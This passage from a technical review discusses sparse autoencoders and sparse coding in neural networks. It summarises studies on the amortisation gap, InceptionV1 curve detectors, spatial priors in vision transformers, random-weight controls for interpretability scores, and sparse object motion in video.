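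O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a general version in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose at most K of N causes are active at once, with K at least 2, and a suitable linear map compresses them into M dimensions. An iterative method can recover the causes if M is larger than roughly K log(N/K). The one-step encoder must still make errors, because the inputs to its N units all lie in an M-dimensional space. Its shortfall relative to the iterative method is called the amortisation gap.

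The condition on M also shows why bursts matter. In the example with 512 features in 64 dimensions, K log(N/K) is about 40 when activity is spread evenly across patches, and about 66 on busy patches when it is uneven. The theory gives the threshold only up to a constant, so we can't conclude from these numbers that recovery succeeds in the first case and fails in the second. But a code with more than enough dimensions for average activity can still have too few for busy patches.

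O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder on synthetic data with 16 causes, 8 dimensions and 3 causes active at a time. When both methods had to learn the basis functions as well as the coefficients, the coefficients from sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than those from the autoencoder. Sparse coding also did better for nearly all other combinations of these three numbers. The causes were uncorrelated and the number active was constant, so the tests do not show how well either method works when causes are active in bursts.

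The results on a real language model were mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,896 basis functions for 768 dimensions. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, and they scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The median score (F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms) was about 0.6 for the sparse autoencoder and for iterative sparse coding, and 0.83 for an autoencoder whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned sparse coding well enough, but its better search for coefficients did not automatically produce features that were easier to describe.

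Correlated features cause another problem when an autoencoder's limit on active units is too low. In the toy data of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), where some features have correlations of 0.4 or −0.4, such an autoencoder learns mixtures of the correlated features instead of the features themselves. This happens even when the true directions are at right angles, so superposition is not the cause. No single limit would be right for every patch of a natural image. Ten active units may be too many for a patch of sky and too few for a patch of foliage, where the autoencoder might merge features that often occur together.

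As with the audio autoencoders, researchers choose how sparse the code is. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, reports setting the sparsity penalty by inspecting the resulting features.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers of InceptionV1, each with two to eight times as many units as its layer had neurons. Most positions in a photograph, such as plain background, produce only small activations. This imbalance resembles the uneven contrast of photographs. To correct for it, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Because of this resampling, a unit's activity during training does not measure how often its feature occurs in photographs.

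Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves, each tuned to a particular orientation, with gaps between some of the orientations. Gorton tested the autoencoder on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some of its units matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

An autoencoder unit that fills a gap between the orientations of two known curve detectors is only moderate evidence of a hidden feature. Orientation varies continuously, so a curve halfway between the two preferred orientations activates both detectors a little. An autoencoder with many spare units can assign one to that combination, whether or not later layers use it as a separate feature.

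The evidence is stronger for one neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, which makes it a natural candidate for superposition. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a remaining "double curve" unit. As Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double unit grew weaker and the other two grew stronger, as expected if the neuron combines two features that seldom occur together. Gorton presents these cases as examples from an early study, not as a systematic survey.

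Gorton first trained an autoencoder on only one branch of the layer, a set of neurons with filters of the same size. A later run on all the branches showed that even the most concentrated features drew only about 80% of their weight from that branch. Many features therefore extend across branches, and an autoencoder trained on one branch captures only part of them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers.

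Features can also be easy to interpret when there is no superposition. O'Neill and colleagues note that Klindt, Sanborn and others (2023) got better interpretability scores on a convolutional network with K-means than with a sparse autoencoder. K-means assigns each input to one cluster, so it never describes an input as a sum of features.

### Neighbouring patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer produces one activation vector for each patch of an image, and sparse autoencoders usually treat these vectors separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that this amounts to assuming that patches are independent. The total penalty is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches does not change it. ICA makes a different assumption, that the causes within one patch are independent, and photographs violate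 both.

In tests on DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues found that the activations of neighbouring patches predicted those of a given patch better than the activations of an equal number of patches from elsewhere in the same image. Nearby patches also remained more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last, so the spatial regularity of photographs persists through the whole network.

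They then built an autoencoder that uses this regularity. It describes each patch as the sum of a smooth part, estimated from neighbouring patches, and a local part for boundaries and small objects. The loss favours smooth parts that agree between neighbours and local parts that differ. On photographs with labelled regions, they took the unit that best detected each class of object and expressed its F1 score as a percentage of the score of a classifier trained on the labels. For autoencoders with a fixed number of active units, this percentage rose from 57.5 to 65.4. A measure of how much more similar the codes were within a region than across its boundary rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Detection also improved with the three other ways of enforcing sparseness.

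The improvement in detection is better evidence than the agreement between neighbours, because the training loss directly rewards that agreement. Unlike the standard encoder, the new one also receives the surrounding patches as input. A test on synthetic data separated the effect of this extra input from that of the spatial penalty by comparing the new design with and without the penalty. The penalty alone raised the F1 score for recovering the true features by up to 6.9 percentage points.

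The new autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately than the standard method, which explained 11 percentage points more of the variance in slow changes across the image and 37 points more in rapid changes. The most accurate description of the activations may therefore not be the most interpretable. The number of features also depends on the description, since one autoencoder may use several units for different parts of a meadow where another uses a single unit for the whole meadow.

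### Networks with random weights

If sparse autoencoders reveal what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with untrained ones and with models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many units as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

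A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 units per autoencoder, then used it to judge whether highlighted words really activated the unit. In many settings, scores were similar for random and trained models, especially the larger ones, while the smallest models showed a clearer gap. Scores were near chance only for a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, even when a word was repeated.

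Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low, and many units responded to only one word or a few. A unit that responds only to the word "guitar" is easy to explain and gets a high score, but even an untrained network can have such a unit.

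There are several ways to read this result:

- **Inherited sparseness.** Words are already sparse, and random weights preserve this. If the input is x = Dz plus noise, where z is sparse, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz plus noise, which is a sum of the same sparse causes with new directions.
- **Sparseness created by the network.** A ReLU produces sparse activity from any input. After a ReLU, even Gaussian noise is zero half the time and has an excess kurtosis of 2.4.
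- **Sparseness imposed by the autoencoder.** With 32 units active on every input, the code is sparse whatever the network does.
- **A lenient score.** The test rewards units that are easy to describe, whether or not the network uses them.

Heap and colleagues found some support for each of the first two explanations in small experiments. Autoencoders needed far fewer active units to describe synthetic data made from sparse causes than to describe Gaussian noise. The difference was much smaller after both datasets passed through a small random network, so the network had made the noise look sparser. The control with random words favours inheritance as the source of the interpretable features, because interpretability disappeared when words no longer had consistent inputs. These explanations are compatible, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters most.

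The growing abstraction in later layers is evidence that autoencoders trained on real models do find something, and the paper does not conclude otherwise. In work it cites on chess-playing models, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. One possible reason is that useful chess concepts need not be rare, so a random network has less structure in its input to pass on.

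Vision models need the same control, because random weights would also preserve some of the structure in photographs. Random filters give heavy-tailed responses to natural patches, and neighbouring patches tend to look alike. An autoencoder trained on the activations of a vision transformer with random weights could therefore find units that are seldom active and cover coherent regions of an image. A unit that detects staircases from many angles would be better evidence of learning, if no unit found in the random network did nearly as well.

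### Sparse changes in video

Small patches contain edges and textures, but the features of interest in a large network are more often objects and their properties. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, looked for sparseness at this level. They used YouTube and street-scene videos in which annotators had outlined objects frame by frame. They measured how much each object's horizontal position, vertical position and area changed across more than 300,000 pairs of successive outlines.

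Most changes were small and a few were very large. Klindt and colleagues fitted the same family of curves that Eichhorn and colleagues used for filter responses, in which a lower shape value means heavier tails. The best-fitting shape value was about 0.5, which corresponds to an excess kurtosis of about 22. For the ICA components of grey patches, the shape value was 0.84 and the excess kurtosis about 4.8. By this measure, object movements have much heavier tails than edge filter responses.

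But only the changes in position and size are sparse. An object in view always has a position and a size, so a network that represents them needs those features on every frame that shows the object. The paper's theory even assumes that the values at any one moment are Gaussian. Sparse changes could help a network that represents what has changed since the last frame, but they don't support the idea that the features of a single photograph are rare.

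Sparse changes can, however, help identify the underlying variables. Klindt and colleagues proved that if the changes are independent and sparser than Gaussian, a model that matches the distribution of successive frames recovers the true variables, apart from their order and signs. Unlike Comon's theorem, this result allows the image to depend nonlinearly on the variables. The model must also have the correct prior, and different values of the variables must always produce different images, which they don't when one object hides another.

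An autoencoder based on this idea learned variables from the outlines of pedestrians in frames 0.15 seconds apart. These variables had an average correlation of 0.80 with true position and size, compared with 0.68 and 0.59 for two earlier methods. On simple shapes that moved like the objects in the YouTube videos, all three methods had correlations of about 0.5, perhaps partly because these images also varied in shape and rotation, which are hard to score by correlation.

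Pooling fast objects with slow ones could also produce the heavy tails, just as varying contrast does for filter responses. The changes are also not independent, because an object approaching the camera usually changes in both position and size, and a sudden camera turn shifts everything in view at once.
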